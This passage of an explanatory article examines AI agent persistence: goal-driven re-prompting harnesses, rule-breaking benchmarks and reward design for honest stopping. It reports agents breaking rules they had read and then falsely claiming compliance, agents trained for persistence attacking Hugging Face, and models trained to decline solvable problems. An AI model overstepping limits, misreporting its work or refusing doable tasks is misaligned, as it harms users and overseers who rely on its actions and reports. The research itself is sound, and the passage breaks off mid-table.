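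This is a correlation, and causation may partly run the other way, since a model with more good ideas has more reason to continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with a median of only 12 steps, compared with 57 for Opus 4.6. Every task also has a known better solution, so the results can't show what persistence does when a task is impossible.

*AutoLab* reviewed all 302 runs that scored zero, about a quarter of the runs by its 11 main models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus often used all their time without submitting anything. On one two-hour task, Kimi K2.6 ran out of time in all three attempts after 2 to 11 steps because it spent the time on extremely long reasoning, which a loop detector that counts tool calls would not have caught.

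Xu and colleagues also tried a keep-going instruction on 25 of the tasks, because models tended to submit too early in a harness called mini-swe-agent. They instructed the agent not to submit its first working version, to continue until it had used a meaningful part of its budget or matched the expert, and to submit only when it had run out of reasonable ideas. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 in this harness and 0.21 in a lighter one, but a run cost $2.05 instead of $0.40. GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower in mini-swe-agent than in the benchmark's standard harness. The effect of the prompt alone is unknown, because the harnesses differ in other ways and there are no scores for mini-swe-agent without the prompt.

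### Harnesses that send the agent back to work

A re-prompting harness adds a check at the point where an ordinary one would return control to the user:

1. The agent writes a reply without a tool call.
2. The harness checks whether the agent has reached the goal and whether any budget remains.
3. If the goal is unmet and budget remains, the harness adds a message telling the agent to continue, and calls the model again.

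OpenAI added such a feature to Codex in April 2026, the `/goal` command. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes it as OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", which means running an agent repeatedly on the same task. The agent itself marks the goal as complete after comparing it with evidence such as test results. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, when the budget runs out, the agent is supposed to summarise its progress, name the obstacles and suggest the next step.

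OpenAI also recommends that users write a "blocked stop condition" into each goal. If no valid approach remains, the agent should stop and report what it tried, what evidence it gathered, what is blocking it and what it needs next. This is a good template for stopping honestly. However, the starter prompt in OpenAI's *Follow a goal* has no such condition: "Complete [objective] without stopping until [verifiable end state]".

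Claude Code has a command of the same name, but Anthropic leaves the decision to a second, smaller model. Each time the agent stops, this model reads the goal and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts:

- "Not yet met" sends the agent back to work, with the reason as guidance.
- "Met" ends the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" ends the goal and records it as failed, with the reason.

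The third verdict records impossible tasks under a separate label. A fresh model may also be less biased toward the current approach than the one doing the work. But it can't run commands or open files, so it has to identify an impossible task from what the agent has already added to the conversation. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the fresh model's verdicts are right.

To limit the run, a user can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal. The small model then judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached that number, so this is less reliable than having the harness count the turns.

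Both harnesses limit re-prompting when the agent answers without using a tool. Codex skips the next automatic re-prompt after one such answer, and Claude Code returns control to the user after several in a row. These safeguards help when an agent has decided to stop and keeps repeating its report. They would not have helped in the POV-Ray run, where the agent sent a command on almost every turn. An agent that loops this way never pauses for the harness to check the goal.

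### Three tasks in which only stopping keeps the rules

Researchers at the AI lab of NAVER, a South Korean internet company, published two studies of persistence in November 2026. The studies used tasks that the agent could complete only by breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop without finishing and report back.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) wrote three such tasks for *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*. In one, the agent has to shrink a collection of records, but the ones it may delete don't free enough space. In another, it has to release a new version of a program that the responsible manager hasn't approved. In the third, it has to send a partner a customer list that includes people whose data the company may not share.

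These tasks ran in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with and without added persistence. In the runs with added persistence, the task included an instruction to keep going, and the agent was re-prompted, up to six times per run, whenever it tried to stop before reaching the goal. A program checked the final state for violations without using a language model as a judge.

Across four models, the share of runs with a violation rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. Four further conditions kept the persistence and added a simulated user, who replied whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The table shows the three open-weights models (144 runs per condition) separately from the commercial one (48).

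| Condition | Three open-weights models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no added persistence | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| No user, added persistence | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| User who agrees | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| User who expresses trust and delegates | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| User who asks for reasons | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Even in the first row, Hermes Agent has its own instruction to keep working until the task is complete. The increase therefore shows the effect of additional pressure to persist.

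Lee and colleagues emphasise the user who asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. With this user, violations by the open-weights models fell to 41.7%, from 68.8% with no user. Most of the reduction also occurred with the silent user, for whom the harness only inserted a note that there was no response. Runs with any type of user also included an approval step before the agent's first change to a file or database. The pauses and this step may explain much of the difference between runs with and without a user.

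The advantage of questions over silence is less certain. The silent, agreeing and delegating users had a combined violation rate of 53.7%, clearly above the questioning user's 41.7%, but about two thirds of that gap comes from the delegating user. GPT-OSS-20B even had slightly fewer violations with the silent user (37.5%) than with the questioning one (39.6%). All the users followed scripts, and the questioning one approved the work whatever the agent answered, whereas a real person might have noticed a bad reason and stopped the run.

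The rates also depended heavily on the task. With added persistence and no user, the open-weights models broke the rule in 97.9% of runs on the software release and 52.1% on the customer list. GPT-5.6 Luna never broke it on the software release in any condition, but broke it in 68.8% of runs on the record collection. There were only three tasks, so a different selection could have produced very different averages.

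Telling agents to keep notes on what they are doing and what each decision is based on can partly replace the questions. In runs without a user, violations across three of the models fell from 51.4% to 35.4% with this instruction, compared with 25.0% for the questioning user. GPT-5.6 Luna did as well with the notes as with the questions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote notes in all 48 runs and broke the rules just as often as without them.

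The same persistence improved results on ten difficult optimisation problems that agents could solve within the rules. The share of runs with a valid solution rose from 60.0% to 78.9%, and the average number of tool calls rose from 12.8 to 32.5. The average quality of the best solution (higher is better) rose from 0.650 before the first re-prompt to 0.780 after the sixth. It stopped improving by the fourth, so a harness could have stopped re-prompting then without lowering this average.

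### Unfinished-Bench

The same team then built a much larger test, described in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). Its 97 scenarios are set in seven fictional organisations, with staff directories, internal documents, chat messages and work tools. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent cannot send them a request.

Each scenario has three versions. In one, the rule appears in an internal document that the task refers to. In another, the user states the same rule in the instruction. The control version has no rule and permits the action. Twelve open models completed 13,968 runs. The runs without persistence also left out Hermes Agent's own completion instructions, so the difference between the runs with and without persistence is sharper than in the smaller study.

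On average, persistence raised violations of rules in documents from 32.2% to 43.6%, and violations of rules stated by the user from 4.7% to 8.5%. These averages combine two very different groups of models:

| Models | Document rule, without persistence | Document rule, with persistence | User's rule, without persistence | User's rule, with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (two sizes), Gemma 4 (three sizes), Muse Glimmer | 61% | 80% | 9% | 15% |
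| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 (two models), GLM 5.3 (two models) | 3% | 7% | 0.4% | 2% |

The choice of model mattered more than persistence. GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs even with persistence, compared with 89.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. Stating the rule in the instruction also helped more than removing persistence did. Developers can therefore lower the risk by copying the relevant rules into the instruction, at least when they know in advance which ones will matter.

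Persistence made the runs much longer. The median number of tool calls rose from 22 to 41, and the number of input tokens rose from 255,000 to 934,000. The extra work could not complete the task within the rules, so even an agent that obeyed them cost the user more money before it stopped.

Agents had usually seen the rule they broke. With persistence, 98.3% of violations of document rules happened after a tool had displayed the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed a sample of the runs and found that in 87 of 98 cases the agent had written the rule down before acting. These agents resemble the one that called the oversized swap partition unrealistic and then requested it anyway. Agents in the sample most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal (83%), while 42% mentioned the sentence in the task telling them to keep going and 37% mentioned a re-prompt. These explanations don't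 prove what caused the behaviour.

In a stronger test of the cause, the harness responded to every stop with a notice that an automatic message had arrived, but did not tell the agent to continue. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, violations did not differ significantly from runs without persistence. Another chance to act was therefore not enough to produce most of the increase, which suggests that the instruction to continue was responsible.

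Re-prompts were only part of that pressure. In 439 pairs of matched runs, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence, and in half of these it did so before receiving any re-prompt. Limiting re-prompts would therefore not prevent many of the added violations. The exact share is uncertain because each combination ran only once. The published rates imply that in about 80 other pairs the agent broke the rule only in the run without persistence, so chance probably explains some of the 439 too.

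In the sample of 178 violations with persistence, agents disclosed the violation in their closing reports in only 67 cases, and in 60 they falsely stated that they had complied with the rules.

Lee and colleagues ran the control version only without persistence, so Unfinished-Bench doesn't show how many more permitted tasks agents would have completed with it. The smaller study measured that benefit, but on optimisation problems that have little in common with its three workplace tasks. A developer can't use either study to calculate how many premature stops a keep-going instruction prevents for each violation it adds.

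The two studies tested only one commercial model between them, and both created persistence through prompts and automatic messages. Training can also make agents persistent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had trained to be persistent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to solve evaluation tasks. Lee and colleagues cite the incident as a reason for their research but do not claim that persistence from training is the same as persistence from a harness.

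## How training on task completion affects stopping

Training changes the model itself, so it can make the model more persistent in every run, whereas an instruction to keep going affects only the runs that include it. Developers now train many agents by reinforcement learning. If they reward an agent only for completing the task, it gets no more reward for stopping and admitting it is stuck than for looping.

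### From scores to changes in the model

A common training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. One round works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, for example eight. The runs differ because the model chooses its words with some randomness.
2. A program gives each run a reward. For a software bug, this is typically 1 if the repaired code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.
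3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the run's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Some variants leave out the division by σ.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that actions from runs with a positive advantage become more likely and actions from runs with a negative advantage become less likely.

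Every action in a run has the same advantage. If an agent repeats a useless command forty times and then passes the tests, training makes the repetition more likely along with the solution. If an agent correctly concludes that its approach can't succeed and reports this, training makes both the conclusion and the report less likely whenever other runs in the group passed.

### Why an honest stop never wins

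Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, with no penalty per step. Let p be the agent's chance of completing the task if it continues until it succeeds or the harness cuts it off. Continuing then has an expected reward of p, while stopping and reporting failure gets 0, so stopping is never better than continuing and is equally good only if p is 0. A false claim of success gets 0 if the checker catches it and 1 if it doesn't, so it is never worse than reporting failure.

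Training on task completion discourages agents from stopping too early, which is useful on solvable tasks. But it may also teach them to continue on tasks they can't complete.

If the developer instead gives a reward s for an honest stop, stopping now is better than continuing to the end only if s is greater than p. The same is true of the fixed reward in *Knowing When to Quit*.

However, the agent can also keep trying until its last turn and, if it hasn't succeeded, stop then to collect s. The expected reward for this is p + (1 − p)s, which is never less than s. So a reward for stopping gives the agent a reason to report failure before the cut-off, but no reason to do so early. To encourage early stopping, each step also needs a penalty, as in the stopping rule.

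These results follow from the rewards alone and describe what an ideal agent would learn.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of eight runs on one task, two pass, three end in an honest stop, and three reach the turn limit. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73. The other six runs each have −0.58, so training discourages the honest stops as much as the cut-offs.

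The table shows how other treatments of the same eight runs would change the advantages.

| Treatment | Passes | Honest stops | Cut-off runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a pass, 0 otherwise | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Cut-off runs count towards the average but not the update | +1.73 | −0.58 | No effect |
| Cut-off runs removed from the group | +1.22 | −0.82 | No effect |
| 0.3 for an honest stop | +1.63 | −0.16 | −0.93 |
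| 0.5 for an honest stop | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |

If the developer excludes cut-off runs from the update, training discourages only the runs that stopped honestly. Removing cut-off runs from the group as well discourages honest stops more strongly, because it raises the group's average reward.

Honest stops have a positive advantage only if s is above 0.4, which is also the success rate of the runs that continued (two of five passed). This is the same condition as before, with p estimated from the group.

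If the task is impossible, all eight runs score 0. Every advantage is zero when all rewards are equal, as *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the model learns nothing from the task. Any positive reward s for honest stops would change this. If the algorithm divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, three honest stops and five other failures would give the stops an advantage of +1.29 and the other runs −0.77, however small s is.

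Many impossible tasks never reach training. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to repair software. They sampled several runs per task and discarded tasks on which every run failed or every run succeeded. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the agent to imitate stronger models' runs, keeping only the successful ones. A run that honestly stopped without fixing the bug would have scored 0 and been excluded, so the agent had no such runs to imitate.

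### Whether to learn from cut-off runs

Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of the runs in *SWE-Master* reached a limit while the agent was still writing tests and revising its code instead of submitting it. Song and colleagues checked the unsubmitted code and found that 24.3% of these runs had already fixed the bug. They attribute the failure to submit to the agent's lack of confidence and to tests so strict that its own code could not pass them. Every run that reached the limit scored 0, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

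One possible remedy is masking, which excludes cut-off runs from the update. Song and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSWE, a 2025 coding agent, found that masking made training more stable. When Song's team tried masking, the reward fell steadily until training collapsed. They think the results differ because DeepSWE started reinforcement learning without an imitation phase and used easier tasks.

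The worked example suggests another possible reason for the collapse, though Song and colleagues did not test it. With masking, a run that reaches the limit has no effect on training, while a wrong submission has a negative advantage. An agent that doubts its solution can therefore avoid the penalty by continuing to the limit.

Their own remedy is to submit whatever code exists when the run reaches a limit. If the code passes, the run earns 0.5, compared with 1 for code that the agent submits itself. This gives the agent a reason to submit unless further work would at least double its chance of success. Reward rose steadily under this scheme. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the two versions also differed in whether cut-off code could earn a reward.

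After reinforcement learning, the agent fixed 61.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 57.8%. Its average run also grew from 94 to 111 turns, and its runs clustered between 120 and 140 turns, just below the limit of 150. This increase came from training mainly on outcomes, although the agent was also told how many turns remained and received the half reward for cut-off code. Further training by imitation, with a new tool for navigating code, shortened the average run to 92 turns while barely changing the success rate (61.0%). Some of the extra turns may therefore have been unnecessary even on solvable bugs.

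Run length can also affect training directly. The original GRPO divides each run's contribution by its length. If one failed run is seven times as long as another, training discourages each of its actions only a seventh as much, which can favour long failures. Partly for this reason, Song and colleagues divide by a constant instead. Tai and colleagues keep dividing by length so that a long run does not count for more than a short one.

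How developers treat cut-off runs matters most on hard tasks, where such runs are common. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 85 difficult repairs and additions to scientific software, with a one-hour limit per run. With every task weighted equally, 37.3% of runs reached the limit, and all of these counted as failures. If training runs reached the limit as often, about three runs in a typical group of eight would be cut off.

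### Penalties for looping and idling

A more direct way to discourage loops is to subtract something from the reward when they occur. Tai and colleagues did this while training a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and examines images. A language model first scores the agent's answer between 0 and 1, with partial credit. The reward then falls by 0.10 for each of these problems:

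- The agent fails after fewer than three tool calls.
- It uses up the text allowance for a single turn without calling a tool or giving a correct answer.
- It keeps repeating stock phrases that indicate stalled reasoning.
- It repeats a search exactly, or sends one that shares most of its words with an earlier search.

The last penalty applies even if the final answer is correct, while the others apply only to unsuccessful runs. A fully correct answer receives an extra 0.10 if the harness didn't have to prompt the agent to use a tool.

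The reward can't fall below zero, so the penalties can lower it only when the answer earns something. An answer worth 0.3 drops to 0.1 if the agent repeated both phrases and searches. But on a question the agent can't answer, looping and stopping honestly will usually both score 0, so the penalties won't teach the agent to prefer stopping.

If negative rewards were allowed, a failed run with repeated phrases and searches would score −0.2, lower than the 0 for an honest stop after a few different searches. But an honest stop after only two searches would score −0.1, even if those searches had shown that the question had no answer.

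The effect of the penalties is unknown because *Long-MDR* compares turn limits and training methods, but not the same training with and without penalties. As the researchers raised the turn limit from 25 to 75, the average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 to 21.7. Throughout training, runs with wrong answers used more tool calls on average than runs with correct answers.

Training can also make an agent's behaviour more repetitive. Tai and colleagues report that partway through training, their agent's choices became much less varied, it increasingly repeated a narrow set of research behaviours, and its reward stopped improving. The researchers went back to an earlier version of the model and resumed training with a stronger reward for varied choices and smaller updates, after which the agent's scores improved again.

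Penalties for loops and cut-offs have to be combined with a reward for the task itself. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a robotics experiment in which a supervisor triggered an emergency stop whenever a simulated lander descended too quickly near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Similarly, an agent trained only to avoid loops and cut-offs could score as well by giving up at once as by finishing the task.

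### Rewards that depend on the budget

A developer can also tell the agent its budget and make the reward depend on staying within it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of doing this. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a text-based game. The budget limited steps, tool calls or tokens, depending on the experiment, and they told the agent how much was left after every turn.

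In the table below, a successful run earns 1 before any penalty. The middle columns show what a failed run would earn after using 20%, 100% or 200% of its budget. The last column shows how far each reward's success rate within the budget fell below the best rate, averaged over all budgets and experiments.

| Reward | Failure at 20% | Failure at 100% | Failure at 200% | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
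| Truncation: the harness ends the run at the limit | 0 | 0 | Not possible | 7.6 points |
| Gate: success counts only within the budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Negative gate: any overspending earns −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 points |
| Sigmoid gate: a smooth penalty beyond the budget | 0 | 0 | −0.76 | 3.8 points |
| Dual: penalties for overspending and for its size | 0 | 0 | −0.5 to −1 | 2.9 points |
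| Linear cost: every step costs something | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 | 3.8 points |
| Sigmoid: a smooth cost that starts early | −0.17 | −0.5 | −0.88 | 4.3 points |

Agents trained only on success used similar amounts whatever their budget was and often exceeded it, even though they received the same budget messages as the other agents. The more effective budget-dependent rewards improved both the success rate within the budget and compliance, which Lamb and colleagues define as the share of runs that end within the budget when nothing forces them to. The improvements extended to budgets not used in training and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

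The negative gate generally produced the best compliance, but agents trained with it succeeded within the budget less often than those trained with the plain gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made them hesitant near the limit. The reward gives agents a reason to hesitate when they must choose between stopping for a reward of 0 and making one more attempt that will exceed the budget if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p − (1 − p), so it is worthwhile only if p is above one half.

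Truncation did worse than the plain gate, although both reward only success within the budget. With the plain gate, an agent can exceed the budget during training, get no reward, and learn from this when other runs in its group succeed. An agent trained with truncation never exceeds the budget in training, so its perfect compliance there doesn't show that it has learned to stop. Even the best agents sometimes exceeded their budgets, and Lamb and colleagues advise keeping a cut-off wherever the limit is strict.

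For stuck tasks, the most important comparison is between the 20% and 100% columns. With most of these rewards, an agent that gives up early earns the same as one that uses its whole budget and then gives up. Only the linear cost and the sigmoid reward favour the early stop. They would also provide a training signal on impossible tasks, because failed runs of different lengths would earn different rewards. But they would favour any early failure, even if the agent was wrong to give up or did not report the problem honestly.

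These predictions follow from the formulas. The experiments measured success and resource use, so they don't show how often agents stopped for good reasons or what they told the user. Most comparisons also use only one training run per reward.

### Paying the agent to admit failure

A fixed reward for stopping can cause problems if it is too high. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a reward scheme that gives a fixed amount b for a reply that no program can check, and r for a reply that passes a check. A checkable reply that passes with probability p earns p × r on average, so the model should prefer it when p × r is greater than b. This is the earlier comparison between s and p, with s = b and r = 1.

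In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a model received a reward of r for correctly answering a school mathematics problem and b for saying "I don't know". Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so the break-even value of b was 0.7r. When b was below this level, no run ended in collapse, which they define as answering at most 20% of new problems. When b was high enough, every run collapsed. In those runs, training made a fairly capable model stop prematurely on most problems.

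A reward can also affect behavior on tasks it wasn't meant for. In another experiment, two models judged whether short programs were correct. They earned one reward for answering "correct" and another for answering "buggy" with an input that made the program fail. When reporting a bug in a faulty program earned three times as much on average as answering "correct", both models called about half of the correct programs buggy, although this could never earn a reward. By analogy, a large reward for stopping on hopeless tasks might lead an agent to abandon solvable ones.

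The best reward for stopping also changes during training. An agent that solves few tasks at first may learn to stop on everything before it has time to improve. Bottman and Oblomkov reduced a similar problem by changing the rewards partway through training. They trained a model to judge whether a statement followed from a set of rules, and gave it a fixed reward for claiming without proof that it did. When this reward was high from the start, the share of honest answers on statements that didn't follow fell to between 4% and 15%, and was still no more than 47% after 160 steps. When the same reward came after a phase with more favourable rewards, the share stayed at 67% or more.

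The equivalent for an agent would be to reward honest stops a little at first and more once the agent is competent. But if the agent is trained on completion alone for too long, a reward for stopping might take effect very slowly, because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model actually does. In Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, the expected pressure towards a reply is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model gives it, so the pressure disappears as h approaches zero. A group of eight runs has a 94% chance of containing at least one honest stop if the agent stops honestly in 30% of its runs, but only an 8% chance if it does so in 1%.

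A model that has learned to make false claims may still contain the information needed to make true ones. In one version of the rule task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. After the model had stopped giving honest answers, the classifier could still detect the truth from its activations. This resembles the behavior of the agents that wrote down why a task was blocked and then carried on, though no one has shown that the cause is the same.

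### Adding unsolvable problems to the training data

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides direct evidence that outcome training makes models less willing to decline, using mathematics problems answered in a single reply. The study trained four models on competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply always received a reward of 0.

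After training, all four models declined unanswerable questions less often. On a set of word problems with missing or contradictory information, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% afterwards. This is consistent with the argument about rewards, but it doesn't establish the same effect for agents, which have many chances to stop and receive new evidence as they work.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by altering solvable problems, for example by deleting a necessary number. Only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these problems, and it still earned 0 on the rest. The table compares the models trained without and with the altered problems.

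| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Correct on school mathematics | Correct on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

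Three of the four models learned to decline most unanswerable questions. The smallest hardly changed on mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. This may be because it rarely declined at first, so training had little to reinforce.

The method has a clear advantage over a fixed reward for stopping, because it rewards stopping only when stopping is right. A model that always declined would get no reward on 90% of the problems. To maximise its reward, the model should decline when the probability that the question is unanswerable is higher than the probability that its answer is correct, so difficulty alone isn't a reason to give up. The developer doesn't have to guess a value for s, but does have to know which training tasks are impossible.

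Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that only about 87% were properly unanswerable. On many of the others, the reward may have trained the models to decline a problem they could have solved.

Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by up to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems. When half the training data was unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. The results don't show how much of this drop came from the model declining solvable problems and how much from having fewer of them to learn from.

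The large improvement on factual questions is harder to interpret because all of those questions were unanswerable, and the only tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. A model that declined every factual question would have had a perfect score. Paired tasks like those in AgentAbstain avoid this problem.

Agent developers could create similar training tasks by removing a necessary tool or file from a solvable one, as FeasiGen does for testing. A few of these tasks would probably still be solvable, as in FeasiGen, and would reward the agent for stopping when it could have finished. The developers would also have to decide what counts as an honest stop. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which uses the unanswerable problems from Shi and colleagues, describes a reply format in which the model declines to guess and then asks a clarifying question or names the missing information. Training an agent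 to end stuck runs this way would give the user something to act on.

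## Asking a human for help

A clarifying question only helps if someone receives it and replies. Escalation needs four things:

- A channel. The harness has to give the agent a way to reach someone, such as a question tool or the closing message of a run.
- Permission. An instruction never to hand back to the user, like the one in OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, tells the agent not to use a channel it has.
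- Recognition. The agent has to notice that it lacks something and can't obtain it alone.
- An answer. Someone has to read the question, know the answer and reply while the reply is still useful.

The agents in Unfinished-Bench had no way to contact the absent managers, so even an agent that recognised the problem could only stop and report it. The customer-service agent that sent the same PIN 18 times could talk to a customer, but it didn't recognise that it could look up the order without a PIN.

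### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition by supplying the other three conditions. It uses 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, in which the agent writes a database query to answer a question. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, creating gaps called blockers. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

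An agent can't guess the answer to a blocker or find it in the files. The researchers kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the information. To succeed, an agent has to ask about every blocker in the task.

In HiL-Bench, an agent asks for help through a tool called `ask_human`, but Llama 3.3 70B answers instead of a person. It compares the question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something from the environment, according to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the results page from Scale AI, which built the test.

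Most blockers become visible only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read only the task description. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would miss most of the blockers.

### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two proportions:

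- Precision = questions that target a real blocker / all questions asked
- Recall = blockers the agent asked about / all blockers in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent asks five questions, three of which each target a different blocker. Its precision is 60%, its recall 75%, and its Ask-F1 67%. A second agent asks a single question, about a real blocker, and scores 40% because it misses the other three. A third asks 40 questions and covers all four blockers, but its precision of 10% brings its score down to 18%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything or by asking one safe question.

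The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, whatever the consequences of a mistake. If a wrong assumption could delete customer records, missing a blocker is much worse than asking a needless question. The tool also addresses at most one blocker per question and rejects broad questions, whereas a colleague would answer both halves of a double question or ask what the agent meant.

### How well the models asked

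The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, with its recall, precision and Ask-F1 when it could use `ask_human`.

| Model and task type | Solved with all information | Solved with `ask_human` | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
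| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

Across both task types, Trinh and colleagues report success rates of 75–89% when the agent had complete information and 4–24% when it had to decide when to ask. Newer models did slightly better, with GPT-5.5 reaching 29% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 28%. The margin of error on such scores is roughly five points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

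Part of the drop comes from having several blockers in every task. The database tasks average four. If Opus 4.6 found each one independently with a probability of 61%, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual success rate of 39%. If a task had only one blocker, the model would find that blocker at least once in three attempts 94% of the time. The drop should therefore be much smaller for an ordinary request with one missing detail than the headline figures suggest, although most users run an agent once, not three times.

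The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually built their solutions on a wrong belief. In one run, a certain column did not exist in the database, according to the documentation, but GPT-5.4 used it in its query. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to get an answer.

Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and then failed to act on it. Trinh and colleagues report that it recognised it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, a category for runs that pursue the wrong goal or invent information. That is 9 of 20 database runs, all without the `ask_human` tool. The agent could not have asked for help in these runs, but it could have stopped and said it was stuck. With the tool available, the figure was 8 of 20, so being able to ask made almost no difference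 in these cases.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning with this reward:

- +0.3 for each question that targets a blocker
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered
- at the end of the run, the share of all blockers that the agent asked about.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of a model on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each type. *HiL-Bench*, a summary of the study, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The models also solved more tasks, although they were not rewarded for correct solutions.

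The version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and the reverse was true, though each version improved less than on the tasks it was trained on. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than rules for one subject. This is plausible, but both sets of tasks came from the same annotation process and used the same question tool, so some of the transfer may come from learning to phrase questions the tool accepts.

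The reward also strongly favours asking. In a task with four blockers, a question that targets a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a needless question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the question targets a new blocker is above about 15%. Every task in training and testing had at least three blockers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would ask unnecessary questions about a complete request. Paired tasks like those in AgentAbstain could test this.

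### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what happens in real use, based largely on interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A "turn" in this study runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

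In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table shows the most common reasons, which Claude itself identified from the records.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
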